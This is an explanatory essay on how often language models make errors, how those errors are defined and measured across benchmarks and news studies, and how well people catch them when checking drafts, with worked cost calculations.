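To combine parts sensibly, an engineer needs to know what each one can do. The traditional answer is a complete specification, but Shaw argues that real software rarely has one. She proposes keeping what she calls "credentials", a record with four fields for each piece of information:

- the attribute, or property of interest
- its value
- its credibility, meaning how far to trust that value
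- its provenance, meaning where the value came from

Her example is latency, the delay before a system responds, which must be no more than 10 milliseconds 90% of the time. A benchmark test gives 8 ± 2 milliseconds, with high credibility. Observation of the system in use gives 9 ± 5 milliseconds, with low credibility. A specification would contain only the 10-millisecond limit, but the credential records all three entries, so an engineer can see that the system passed its test and that there is weak evidence it may be too slow in practice.

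Shaw designed credentials for software components, but the same fields could describe a chatbot's summary of a contract. The figures here are invented:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that the contract supports | At least 98% | Not applicable | The firm's requirement |
| Statements that the contract supports | 99% | Low | Developer's test on news articles |
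| Statements that the contract supports | 96% | High | Firm's test on 200 old contracts |
| Notice period | 90 days | High | Lawyer compared it with the contract |
| Exceptions to the limit on liability | None | Low | Chatbot's output, unchecked |

The developer's figure would satisfy the firm, but the result of the firm's own test on the right kind of document would not. For this contract, the lawyer can rely on the notice period given in the summary but should look for exceptions to the limit on liability. The summary would have presented both terms in the same confident tone.

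Someone has to fill in the table, though, and each entry takes time. Shaw wants engineers to have a "field guide" listing what each method of checking can establish, how much it costs and how much confidence it gives, so that they can pick the cheapest combination that is good enough. She presents both the guide and the method of choosing from it as open problems. Bridge builders had tables of material properties for a century before they could formally analyse a bridge, but people who build with language models have nothing as settled.

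### Tasks that suit an unreliable text generator

In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a newsletter post that called it a "bullshit generator" but explained why it could still be very useful. They identified three kinds of suitable task. In the first, such as finding a fault in a program, the user can easily check the answer. In the second, such as writing fiction, truth does not matter. In the third, such as translation, the training text includes many correct examples, which act as a source of truth.

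Easy checking is the most widely useful of these conditions, but fewer tasks meet it than it may seem. Someone who asks for Adam Kalai's birthday can check the answer only by finding the birthday somewhere else, so the chatbot saves no time. Checking is worthwhile when recognising a right answer takes much less work than producing one. For example, a programmer whose program crashes on a certain input can make the suggested change and run it again.

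One programmer with decades of experience tracked his use of a coding assistant that suggests the next line or two. He accepted about half of its suggestions unchanged and edited another fifth. The other 30% were wrong or irrelevant. That error rate would be terrible for an encyclopaedia, but it hardly mattered to him because he could spot a bad suggestion at a glance and keep typing.

The condition about truth is not simple to apply, because truth may matter for only part of a task. A novelist may not care whether a character's village exists but may care a great deal whether the trains in her book ran in 1910. The accuracy of translation also varies by language, because a model was trained on far more correct French than correct Māori. Even where errors are easy to find, the user will miss some, so the decision also depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

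### A worked decision

In an invented example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand. A language model drafts it in 2 minutes, and a person checks the draft in 15. One draft in ten is wrong. The person catches 80% of the wrong drafts and redoes each of those from scratch by hand.

Every draft costs 17 minutes to generate and check. In 8% of cases the person catches an error and spends another 60 minutes, which adds an average of 4.8 minutes. In the remaining 2% the error gets through. If *L* is the loss from a missed error, measured in minutes of work, the expected cost of the task is

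17 + 4.8 + 0.02*L* = 21.8 + 0.02*L*

This is below 60 minutes as long as *L* is less than 38.2/0.02, or 1,910 minutes (about 32 hours). If the person's time costs £60 an hour, using the model is cheaper than doing the work by hand only when a missed error would cost less than £1,910.

The same figures also show when checking is worthwhile. Without a check, the task takes 2 minutes plus an average loss of 0.1*L*. Checking takes 19.8 minutes more on average, including the time spent redoing wrong drafts, but prevents four fifths of the losses, so it is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 247.5 minutes, or about four hours. For someone who wants titles for a talk, *L* is far lower, and they can sensibly use the output without checking it.

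Changing the share of errors that the person catches makes little difference to the time spent but a great deal of difference to the decision:

| Share of errors caught | Average time per task | Tasks with a missed error | Loss above which doing it by hand is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0 minutes | 5% | 800 minutes |
| 80% | 21.8 minutes | 2% | 1,910 minutes |
| 95% | 22.7 minutes | 0.5% | 7,460 minutes |

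A careless checker finishes slightly sooner because they redo fewer drafts. Someone who judged the tool by time saved would therefore rate the careless checker's results as the best of the three. The 80% is only an assumption, and experiments are needed to find out how often people really catch these errors.

#### When people make errors too

People also make mistakes when they do the work by hand, though the discussion so far has assumed they don't. According to research that Shaw cites, more than 20% of patients who read the notes from their doctor's visits found a mistake, and they considered over 42% of those mistakes serious.

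Suppose that 1% of hand-done results, including those the person redoes after rejecting a draft, contain an error that loses as much time as one of the model's. Counting expected losses, work by hand then takes 60 + 0.01*L* minutes, and work with the model takes 21.8 + 0.0208*L*. The limit on *L* rises from 1,910 minutes to about 3,540. If people's own error rate is above roughly 2.2%, more errors get through when they work by hand than when they check a draft. The model then saves time however large the loss is, so high stakes become a reason to use it.

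That result depends on comparing a checked draft from the model with unchecked work done by hand. A firm that would spend 15 minutes checking the model's draft could also have a second person check the work done by hand. When the stakes are high, the comparison should include that option, because otherwise the benefit of checking looks like a benefit of using the model.

The calculation also uses averages, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. A firm that does the task 1,000 times can expect about 20 missed errors at the 80% catch rate. If each one loses the firm a day's work, it can absorb them. If one of them could bankrupt the firm or kill a patient, the average loss per task is the wrong measure. Shaw's chart handles such cases better because it calls for stronger evidence when the consequences are serious, instead of averaging them with the rest.

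### An instrument with no stated tolerance

The most obvious difference between a language model and a measuring instrument is that the instrument comes with a stated tolerance. A thermometer's maker may state that it is accurate to within 0.1 degrees, and the user can rely on that figure for any patient. A language model's error rate varies with the task and, as Fayyad says, with the wording of the prompt. If the user in the worked example believed that 10% of drafts were wrong when the real figure was 30%, the true limit on the acceptable loss would be about 477 minutes instead of 1,910. The user would then rely on the tool for work with a possible loss between those two limits, which should be done by hand.

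Some instruments are less reliable than a thermometer. Shaw describes a test of wrist-worn heart rate monitors in which 95% of readings came within about 35 to 40 beats per minute of the true rate. Accuracy varied by brand and was generally worse during exercise, but people still find these monitors useful. The results of ordinary software can also vary without warning. Shaw mentions scripts for analysing chemistry data that gave correct results on two operating systems but were wrong by almost 1% on two others, which cast doubt on more than 150 published studies.

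However, a runner can tell when she is exercising, so she can learn when to distrust the monitor. A chatbot's user can judge only roughly, from the subject, when to distrust the model. Most people could guess that a model is more reliable on the capital of France than on a little-known academic's birthday, but they have no way to tell that a particular contract clause is of a kind the model often gets wrong.

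Users can measure the error rate on their own work instead of waiting for the developer to state one, but this takes more effort than people might expect. If a firm thoroughly checks 200 drafts and finds 20 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 15%. If it checks only 20 and finds none wrong, it still cannot rule out a rate of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also goes out of date. Shaw points out that suppliers of online software update it continually and without notice, so a firm may measure one model in March and use another in April.

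#### Errors that repeat

A tool's errors may also be correlated. If each of ten contract drafts has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the drafts all depend on the same misunderstanding of a legal term, that chance could be as high as 10%, even though the average number of errors is the same. A business that can survive an occasional bad contract may not survive the same mistake in all of them.

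Measuring instruments can also repeat the same error. A scale that reads 2% heavy does so every time, so its owner can correct the reading by subtracting the excess. Repeated errors in language model output are sometimes as easy to correct, because someone who finds one can search for the others, but they are most dangerous before anyone has found the first.

That may take a long time. A broken speedometer is often easy to spot because it shows zero on the motorway, but a wrong answer can look just like a right one, as the false titles for Kalai's dissertation did. This affects the worked decision because the checker's 80% success rate is an average. If the errors that are hardest to see also cause the largest losses, the checker may catch 80% of the errors but prevent much less than 80% of the loss.

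A language model can still be called an inexact tool, but the label gives users very little guidance until someone has measured how inexact the model is on the task in question.

#### Whose job is it?

Critics of the word "hallucination" fear that it helps companies avoid blame, but the tool comparison could too. A developer can sell an unreliable product, warn that it makes mistakes and leave customers to find them. Fayyad comes close to accepting this arrangement when he says that auto-complete "leaves it to you" to notice the error and fix it.

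Shaw places the duty on software engineers. She tells them that they remain responsible when they give up on complete correctness, and that they take on a new obligation to decide how much confidence each application requires. On her account, a company that builds a chatbot for hospitals would have to do more than tell doctors to check everything. It would have to know how often the output was wrong and design the product so that a busy doctor could realistically find the errors.

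People who expect errors might also put less pressure on developers to reduce them. This need not happen, since engineers have allowed for weak steel while also trying to make stronger steel. In the worked example, halving the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 5% saves only 2.4 minutes per task, but it raises the acceptable loss from 1,910 minutes to 4,060, so people could use the model for work that was previously too risky. OpenAI's proposal to penalise confident errors fits this approach well, because it would leave the checker fewer bad drafts to find.

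### Autocomplete and routine work

Supporters of the tool comparison often also have a low opinion of what the tool can do. Fayyad used the phrase "glorified auto-complete" in 2023. In July 2026, Shaw still held that AI is better at routine engineering, which builds variants of familiar solutions, than at innovative engineering, which finds new ones. She thinks AI should do work that is well understood, tedious and error-prone for people, and that people should do the rest.

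Shaw's main reason is that much of what engineers rely on never reaches the training data. She once visited a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The managers had expected better control of the plant but were disappointed, because experienced operators had been catching trouble early by noticing a new smell or a change in a sound as they walked around, and they couldn't do that from the control room. A model trained on the plant's records would lack those signs too. Shaw calls such records "digital shadows" because they capture only part of what they represent. She also cites several papers from a 2026 conference on software architecture, in which AI tools largely succeeded in working out from code how a program's parts fit together, but largely failed to recover the designers' reasons for arranging them that way.

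Results in mathematics from the same year are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only do routine work. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, is meant to be at the level of mathematical research. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of that tier. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch now considered the tier too easy to be useful. "Auto-complete" may still describe how such a model produces text, but the term doesn't indicate how difficult a problem the model can solve.

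Shaw could answer that a mathematics problem states everything needed to solve it, while she is concerned with requests that leave out what the client never thought to mention, as with the chemical reactor. A model can then solve the stated problem brilliantly without solving the one the client needs solved. This is a good defence of her point about missing context, but not of the distinction between routine and innovative work. A research problem can be new and fully stated, and a routine request for a spreadsheet can depend on office habits that nobody has written down. The amount of unwritten context in a task seems a better guide to where the tool will fail than the task's novelty.

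That boundary can also move. Shaw mentions a commercial product, Unblocked, that is meant to reconstruct a software project's background from its notes and conversations. A plant could install sensors for smells and sounds after asking its operators what they notice. The conference papers show what the tools of 2026 missed. Later tools with access to more of the designers' discussions might recover more.

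A very capable model can still be inexact. It may solve a research problem and then give the wrong date for the paper that first posed it. But greater capability undermines the worked decision, which assumed that the user could do the task by hand in an hour and recognise a bad draft in 15 minutes. If the model produces a proof that nobody in the organisation could have written, they have no version of their own to compare it with. Checking it then requires either an expert, who may take days, or software that can verify each step.

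## What should count as an error, and how often do current models make one?

The worked example about drafting with a language model used an assumed error rate of one draft in ten. Measuring the actual rate requires a definition of a wrong draft, and researchers disagree on one. In tests from 2025 and 2026, error rates ranged from about 5% to more than 70%, partly because the models and tasks differed and partly because the testers counted errors differently.

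### What researchers have counted

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 research papers with "hallucination" in the title. All dealt with text and appeared between 2021 and 2025 at five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 32 of them (35%) defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 36 counted any factual error, however the model expressed it. Of the rest, 19 counted output that was unfaithful to a source, and four counted output that contradicted itself.

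Suppose a model produces "I'm not sure, but it may have been 2002" when the right answer is 2001. This is a hallucination under the second definition but not under one that requires confidence, because the reader has been warned.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The 24 volunteers may not represent the whole field, but they were describing their own papers, so the gap between what they recommended and what they did is hard to dismiss.

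Kim and colleagues recommend counting only confident errors as hallucinations, because a hedged error gives the reader a cue to check.

### One question in eleven wordings

They also want to separate errors by whether the model could have produced the right answer. Their test is to ask again without adding any information:

1. Ask the original question. If the answer is right, there is no error to classify.
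2. If it is wrong, ask the question again in other wordings, with different instructions about the form of the answer and at different temperature settings.
3. If any of the new answers is right, label the error a "semantic illusion".
4. If none is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, label it "expressed uncertainty".
5. If every answer is wrong and confident, label it a "confabulation".

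The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" has a narrower meaning here than in medicine, since it covers only errors that persist through every rewording.

In the following invented example, three models give the same wrong year for Adam Kalai's 2001 dissertation but respond differently to ten paraphrases of the question.

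| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: In what year did Adam Kalai complete his doctoral dissertation? | 2002 | 2002 | 2002 |
| 1. What year is Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation from? | 2002 | 2002 | 2002 |
| 2. When did Adam Kalai finish his PhD dissertation? | 2003 | 2005 | 2002 |
| 3. Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation dates from which year? | 2002 | 2002 | 2005 |
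| 4. Give the year of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation. | **2001** | 2003 | 2002 |
| 5. Which year did Adam Kalai complete his PhD dissertation? | 2002 | 2002 | 2007 |
| 6. Adam Kalai wrote a doctoral dissertation. In what year did he finish it? | 2002 | **I don't know** | 2002 |
| 7. What is the year of completion of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | 2003 | 2002 | 2002 |
| 8. Please tell me the year Adam Kalai finished his doctoral dissertation. | 2002 | 2002 | 2002 |
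| 9. State the year in which Adam Kalai completed his dissertation. | 2002 | 2005 | 2005 |
| 10. Adam Kalai finished his PhD dissertation in what year? | 2002 | 2002 | 2002 |
| **Label** | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation |

All three models would have confidently answered 2002 to someone who asked only the original question. Under this scheme, however, Model B did not hallucinate, because it answered "I don't know" to a wording that person never used. The label describes how a model handles a question in general, so it may not describe the answer that person read.

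Allowing a model to say "I don't know" changes the figures considerably. Kim and colleagues first used three instructions that asked only for a short answer. Of the errors, 36% were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% expressed uncertainty. They then added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed (64%). The share of errors that counted as hallucinations therefore dropped from 98% to 68%, although the models were the same. Developers can learn from this drop that many confident errors would become abstentions if the prompt allowed them, but that doesn't help a person who has already received the wrong year.

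Ten paraphrases are usually enough to settle the label. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed with labels based on thirty, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a model that can produce the right answer may do so only rarely. For the typical semantic illusion, Google's Gemma 3 12B was right on 17% of the thirty wordings and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 13%. If each wording has an independent 13% chance of success, all ten will fail about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound because one more paraphrase might recover the answer.

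Lucky guesses can bias the test the other way. A model that guessed at random among ten plausible years would hit the right one at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable, which rules out accidental hints but not lucky guesses. The test therefore probably makes models look better than they are on questions with few plausible answers.

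### Which errors can existing methods correct?

Researchers have published many methods for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Kim and colleagues ran 14 of them on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. Seven of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between several answers or patterns in the model's internal activity. Their average results were as follows:

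| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed (labels without the "I don't know" instruction) | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed (labels with it) | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected (labels without it) | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected (labels with it) | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The methods corrected around 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and hardly any confabulations. This difference is convincing because the results for individual methods were close to these averages. The evidence on detection is weaker. On average, methods missed half of the confabulations that remained when the model could abstain, but the standard deviation between methods was 33.5 percentage points, so some must have detected far more than others.

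These detectors also gave their highest hallucination scores to text that expressed uncertainty. A method could therefore get good results by flagging answers that already contained a warning, while missing errors that readers would not notice.

Kim and colleagues adequately answer the objection that the result is true by definition because a confabulation is an error that rewording cannot fix. They reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the same gap appeared with methods that don't use paraphrases. Still, it isn't very surprising that an error is easier to correct, by almost any means, when the model sometimes gets the question right. Both models are also much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, so the percentages should not be applied to those chatbots.

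Despite these doubts, it still makes sense to try another wording before connecting a model to a new database. Rewording takes seconds and may recover a right answer, while connecting a database can take months. In the audit, 15% of papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and most of these had not checked whether rewording would be enough.

### Errors as a share of what?

Once testers have agreed on what an error is, they still have to divide the number of errors by something. OpenAI's 2025 comparison of two models on SimpleQA, in which gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%, shows how much this matters. A reader can turn the results that Kalai and colleagues gave into an error rate in at least three ways:

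| Errors as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions attempted | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

o4-mini's error rate was nearly three times as high on the first measure, but only about 1.4 times as high on the second. A person reading an answer needs the second figure, because the model has already answered. More than half of the answers that even the better model gave to these questions were wrong.

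The third measure, usually called the "hallucination rate", is how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it didn't get right. Despite its name, it measures restraint rather than the chance that an answer is wrong.

Models with the same knowledge can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe people, places and other entities drawn from a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a description that matched the entity 38.8% of the time. But Llama was wrong 30% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer nearly a third of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%.

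Models can also abstain too often. On the same test, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions. A low error rate is less impressive if the user has to look up half of the answers elsewhere, so reports should give the abstention rate alongside any error rate.

### Recall without search

The most current figures for recall come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of factual knowledge, which models take without search tools. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science, and the humanities and social sciences. When the test launched in November 2025, the company added a point for each correct answer, subtracted one for each wrong answer and gave zero for an abstention, producing a net score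 from −100 to 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision, reports the net score, accuracy and the "hallucination rate", which is the third measure above. Any two of these are enough to work out how often a model was wrong, as the table does for three models. The figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded. GPT-5.5 took the earlier version of the test, whose results date from April 2026.

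| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 answered most of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest. A headline saying that it "hallucinates 86% of the time" would therefore be badly wrong.

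Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the revised test, but it was wrong nearly five times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon. The choice between them depends on how harmful an error is. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and an abstention scores zero, Fable averages 0.68 − 0.22*L* and Carbon about 0.59 − 0.05*L*. Carbon therefore scores higher when *L* is more than roughly half a point. Someone who wants ideas to follow up might prefer Fable, but a pharmacist checking a dose would have good reason to choose Carbon, which abstains more often.

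These results are much better than those of a year earlier. When the test was new, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had scored above zero, with a top score of 13. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44, and Carbon scored 54 on the revised version. The revision lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy, so it cannot explain the rise.

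The choice of questions affects how to read the error rates. A test with the easy questions removed will show a higher error rate than a user would see when asking a mixture of easy and hard ones. Models might also have learned the published questions in training, but this seems not to have inflated the scores. Artificial Analysis compared public with private questions for 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points.

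The tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest "hallucination rate" on the September version, at 1%. A model that can answer very little can keep this rate low by abstaining almost every time, but it would be a poor choice for someone who wants to learn something.

#### How the wording changes the rate

The form of a question also affects the error rate. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that do not exist. When asked whether one existed, the models wrongly treated it as real 16.2% of the time. When asked what it meant, which assumes that it exists, they made up an answer 33.4% of the time. The rate roughly doubled even though a good response requires the same facts in both cases.

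The six main models also differed widely. Gemma 3 invented answers in 73.3% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. The models that invented fewer answers also tended to abstain more often on things that do exist, so part of their advantage came from answering less often overall rather than from recognising fakes.

A trainee who consults a chatbot about an unfamiliar term in a contract will probably ask what it means, which is the wording that produces more errors.

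### Confidence scores

A user could tolerate a high error rate if the model attached a reliable probability to each answer. Kim and colleagues asked models from several families for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, using about 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 4,300 from SimpleQA. The models consistently gave high scores to wrong answers and scores close to zero when they declined to answer, so the scores added little to what a user could already learn from the wording of the responses.

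Scores like these can do harm if a user relies on them. If only 60 of every 100 answers given at 90% confidence were right, a user who checked only the answers below 90% would accept the 40 wrong ones.

Four leading models of late 2025 were also overconfident in the SimpleQA trial with stated penalties. The AA-Omniscience results suggest that some later models are better at choosing when to abstain. When Gemini 4 Carbon did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 11% of the time. But this rate reflects a single decision about whether to answer, so it does not prove good calibration.

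### News answers with search

Questions about news are a different task, because the facts may be newer than the training text and the chatbot has to search for them. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reported the largest study that used human graders. Journalists from public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. A toolkit from the EBU and BBC defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user, and gives the study's scope as 18 countries and 14 languages.

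The 45% includes problems with sources, context and the separation of opinion from fact, as well as accuracy, though it is often quoted as an error rate. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and serious problems with sources, such as a missing or incorrect attribution, affected 31%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. The 20% is the closer measure of how often the facts are wrong, but the 31% also matters to a journalist who plans to cite the source.

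The study repeated part of an earlier one by the BBC, and on that part the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% over the year, according to the EBU and BBC. Markowska reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had results similar to the international ones. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the October figures in July 2026, when the products they described were at least nine months old.

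A more recent study found a higher error rate on a narrower subject. In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI published the results of a test that put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and that the figure for Grok was nearly 52%. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain a buried error. If that finding holds up, readers who treat polish as a sign of accuracy will judge answers less accurately than readers who ignore it.

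The EBU's 20% covers major accuracy problems in all kinds of news, while Forum AI's 36% covers any factual error in answers about elections, so the two figures don't show that news answers got worse between the studies. The graders also differed. Forum AI used its own AI model, which it had built with advice from experts, and automated graders make errors too. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, and that a grader catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the correct answers. It will flag 18% of all answers, and half of those will be correct. Anthropic responded to Forum AI's study by asking to see the underlying data.

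Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each answer makes 20 factual statements, and each statement has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Forum AI's 36% could therefore be consistent with a low error rate per statement. Which rate a user needs depends on whether they rely on the whole answer or one statement in it.

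Chatbots did much better in a third test. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote questions that treated false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia as true. One asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes 30 questions put to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

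Thirty questions are too few for a precise error rate, and they were all of one kind. But this test, unlike the other two, compares the chatbot with what people would otherwise use. A chatbot that is wrong one time in five may still be an improvement if the alternative is wrong more often.

### Summaries, law and medicine

When a model works from a document, a count of false statements can miss the most harmful errors. A summary can leave out an essential clause even if every sentence in it is true. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which first-year students revised their clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom. A test only for false statements would not detect these omissions.

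ChatEurope (2026) describes the same difficulty with a European news chatbot, built jointly by several media organisations, that answers only from articles journalists have vetted. The team first chose the fastest model available, but its answers left out details that were in the articles. They replaced it with a slower, more capable model and judged the answers clearly better. The team gives only its own judgement, not a measured rate, but the improvement suggests that omissions depend on the model as much as on the source.

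In law, testers have started to treat a false statement as disqualifying. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a test by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. This version has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. Since the latest revision, the judges also compare the work with the source documents, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

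This rule reflects a client's point of view better than an average over statements would. A lawyer can't use a contract that is 98% right if the other 2% is an invented exception. But the final score can't be converted into an error rate, because a task can fail through an omission or poor reasoning as well as a false statement.

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, has the same limitation. It grades models' responses in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. A model that states nothing false can still lose marks for failing to advise a visit to the emergency department. The health questions in AA-Omniscience do measure false answers, but only to factual questions answered from memory, which are a small part of what a doctor would use a model for. None of these tests measures how often a draft note would lead to the wrong treatment, which is the figure a hospital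 most needs.

### How much does retrieval help?

Looking things up should help most when the model lacks the fact. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while methods that worked only on the model's output or internal activity corrected almost none. Still, 20% is low for a remedy aimed at this kind of error. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the supplied material contains the missing fact. The methods they tested also added material regardless of the type of error.

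ChatEurope's team reports the same condition for its chatbot, which received almost 89,700 messages from July 2025 to October 2026. The approach works as long as the articles contain the answer, but many users wanted advice on their personal situation, which news articles can't provide. The chatbot did best when a question named a topic, a place and a period. With vaguer questions it was more likely to draw on articles from the wrong time. Supplying the right article wasn't enough, because the team also had to make sure that the model relied on the articles and not on its general knowledge.

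Retrieval also introduces errors in how models choose and use sources. In Forum AI's test, 35% of the answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT. The EBU's graders found serious problems more often with sources than with accuracy.

Comparing the recall figures with the news figures does not isolate the effect of search, because the questions, models and graders all differ. The comparison between two versions of Facebook's Blender chatbot comes closer. Blender's error rate fell by about two thirds with search, though it was a much weaker model than today's. Axios describes later experience more cautiously, saying that retrieval has begun to make answers more accurate, but not 100% accurate.

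### Could a user adopt one of these figures?

The rates above come from questions chosen for other purposes, so users can't learn their own error rate from them. AA-Omniscience, for example, leaves out questions that are easy for models. Suppose a model has a published error rate of 22% on questions that hard and is wrong on 1% of easy ones. A user whose questions are nine-tenths easy will see an error rate of about 3%, while a user with an even mixture will see 11.5%.

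Performance also varies by subject. In Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results, models from three companies led in the six subject areas, so the best model overall was not always the best for law or software.

None of the figures can therefore serve as a tolerance for a particular user's task. A buyer can still use them to rule out a model that answers when it should abstain, and they show that restraint and accuracy are different qualities, which a buyer should compare separately. The large gains on AA-Omniscience within a year are also a reason to distrust any rate measured on last year's model.

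They also show what a firm should record when it tests a model on its own work. Suppose a law firm asks for summaries of 200 old contracts. The model declines 40, and 12 of the other 160 summaries contain an error that could mislead a client. The error rate is 6% of the requests but 7.5% of the summaries that the firm's lawyers would read, and the firm should use the second figure when deciding whether to use the tool. It should also take into account the 40 contracts the model declined, because somebody will have to summarise them by hand. Before counting errors, the firm would have to decide whether leaving out a clause is one. For a contract it plainly is, though most of the definitions in the 91 audited papers would not have included it.

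## Do people catch the errors when they check?

The worked example about drafting assumed that a person who checks a model's output catches 80% of the errors. In several experiments people caught far fewer, even doctors who had just been trained to question a chatbot's answers. People check best when they could have done the task well without the model.

### People and AI working together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did a task separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The review is therefore a broad test of human checking, although most of the systems were older kinds of AI than language models.

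The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The pairs did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a *g* of −0.23, which is usually considered a small effect.

Two tasks in the review show how much the result can vary. The AI system was equally accurate in both:

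| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People who were good at recognising birds corrected many of the system's mistakes and gained from its right answers. People who were poor at spotting fake reviews would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The same pattern appeared across the whole review: people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

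People usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. That puts them in much the same position as the people who judged the hotel reviews.

The kind of task also mattered. Pairs showed an average loss when they chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and an average gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A lawyer who drafts a contract with a model is creating something, but when she checks whether clause 14 is correct, she is choosing between fixed options.

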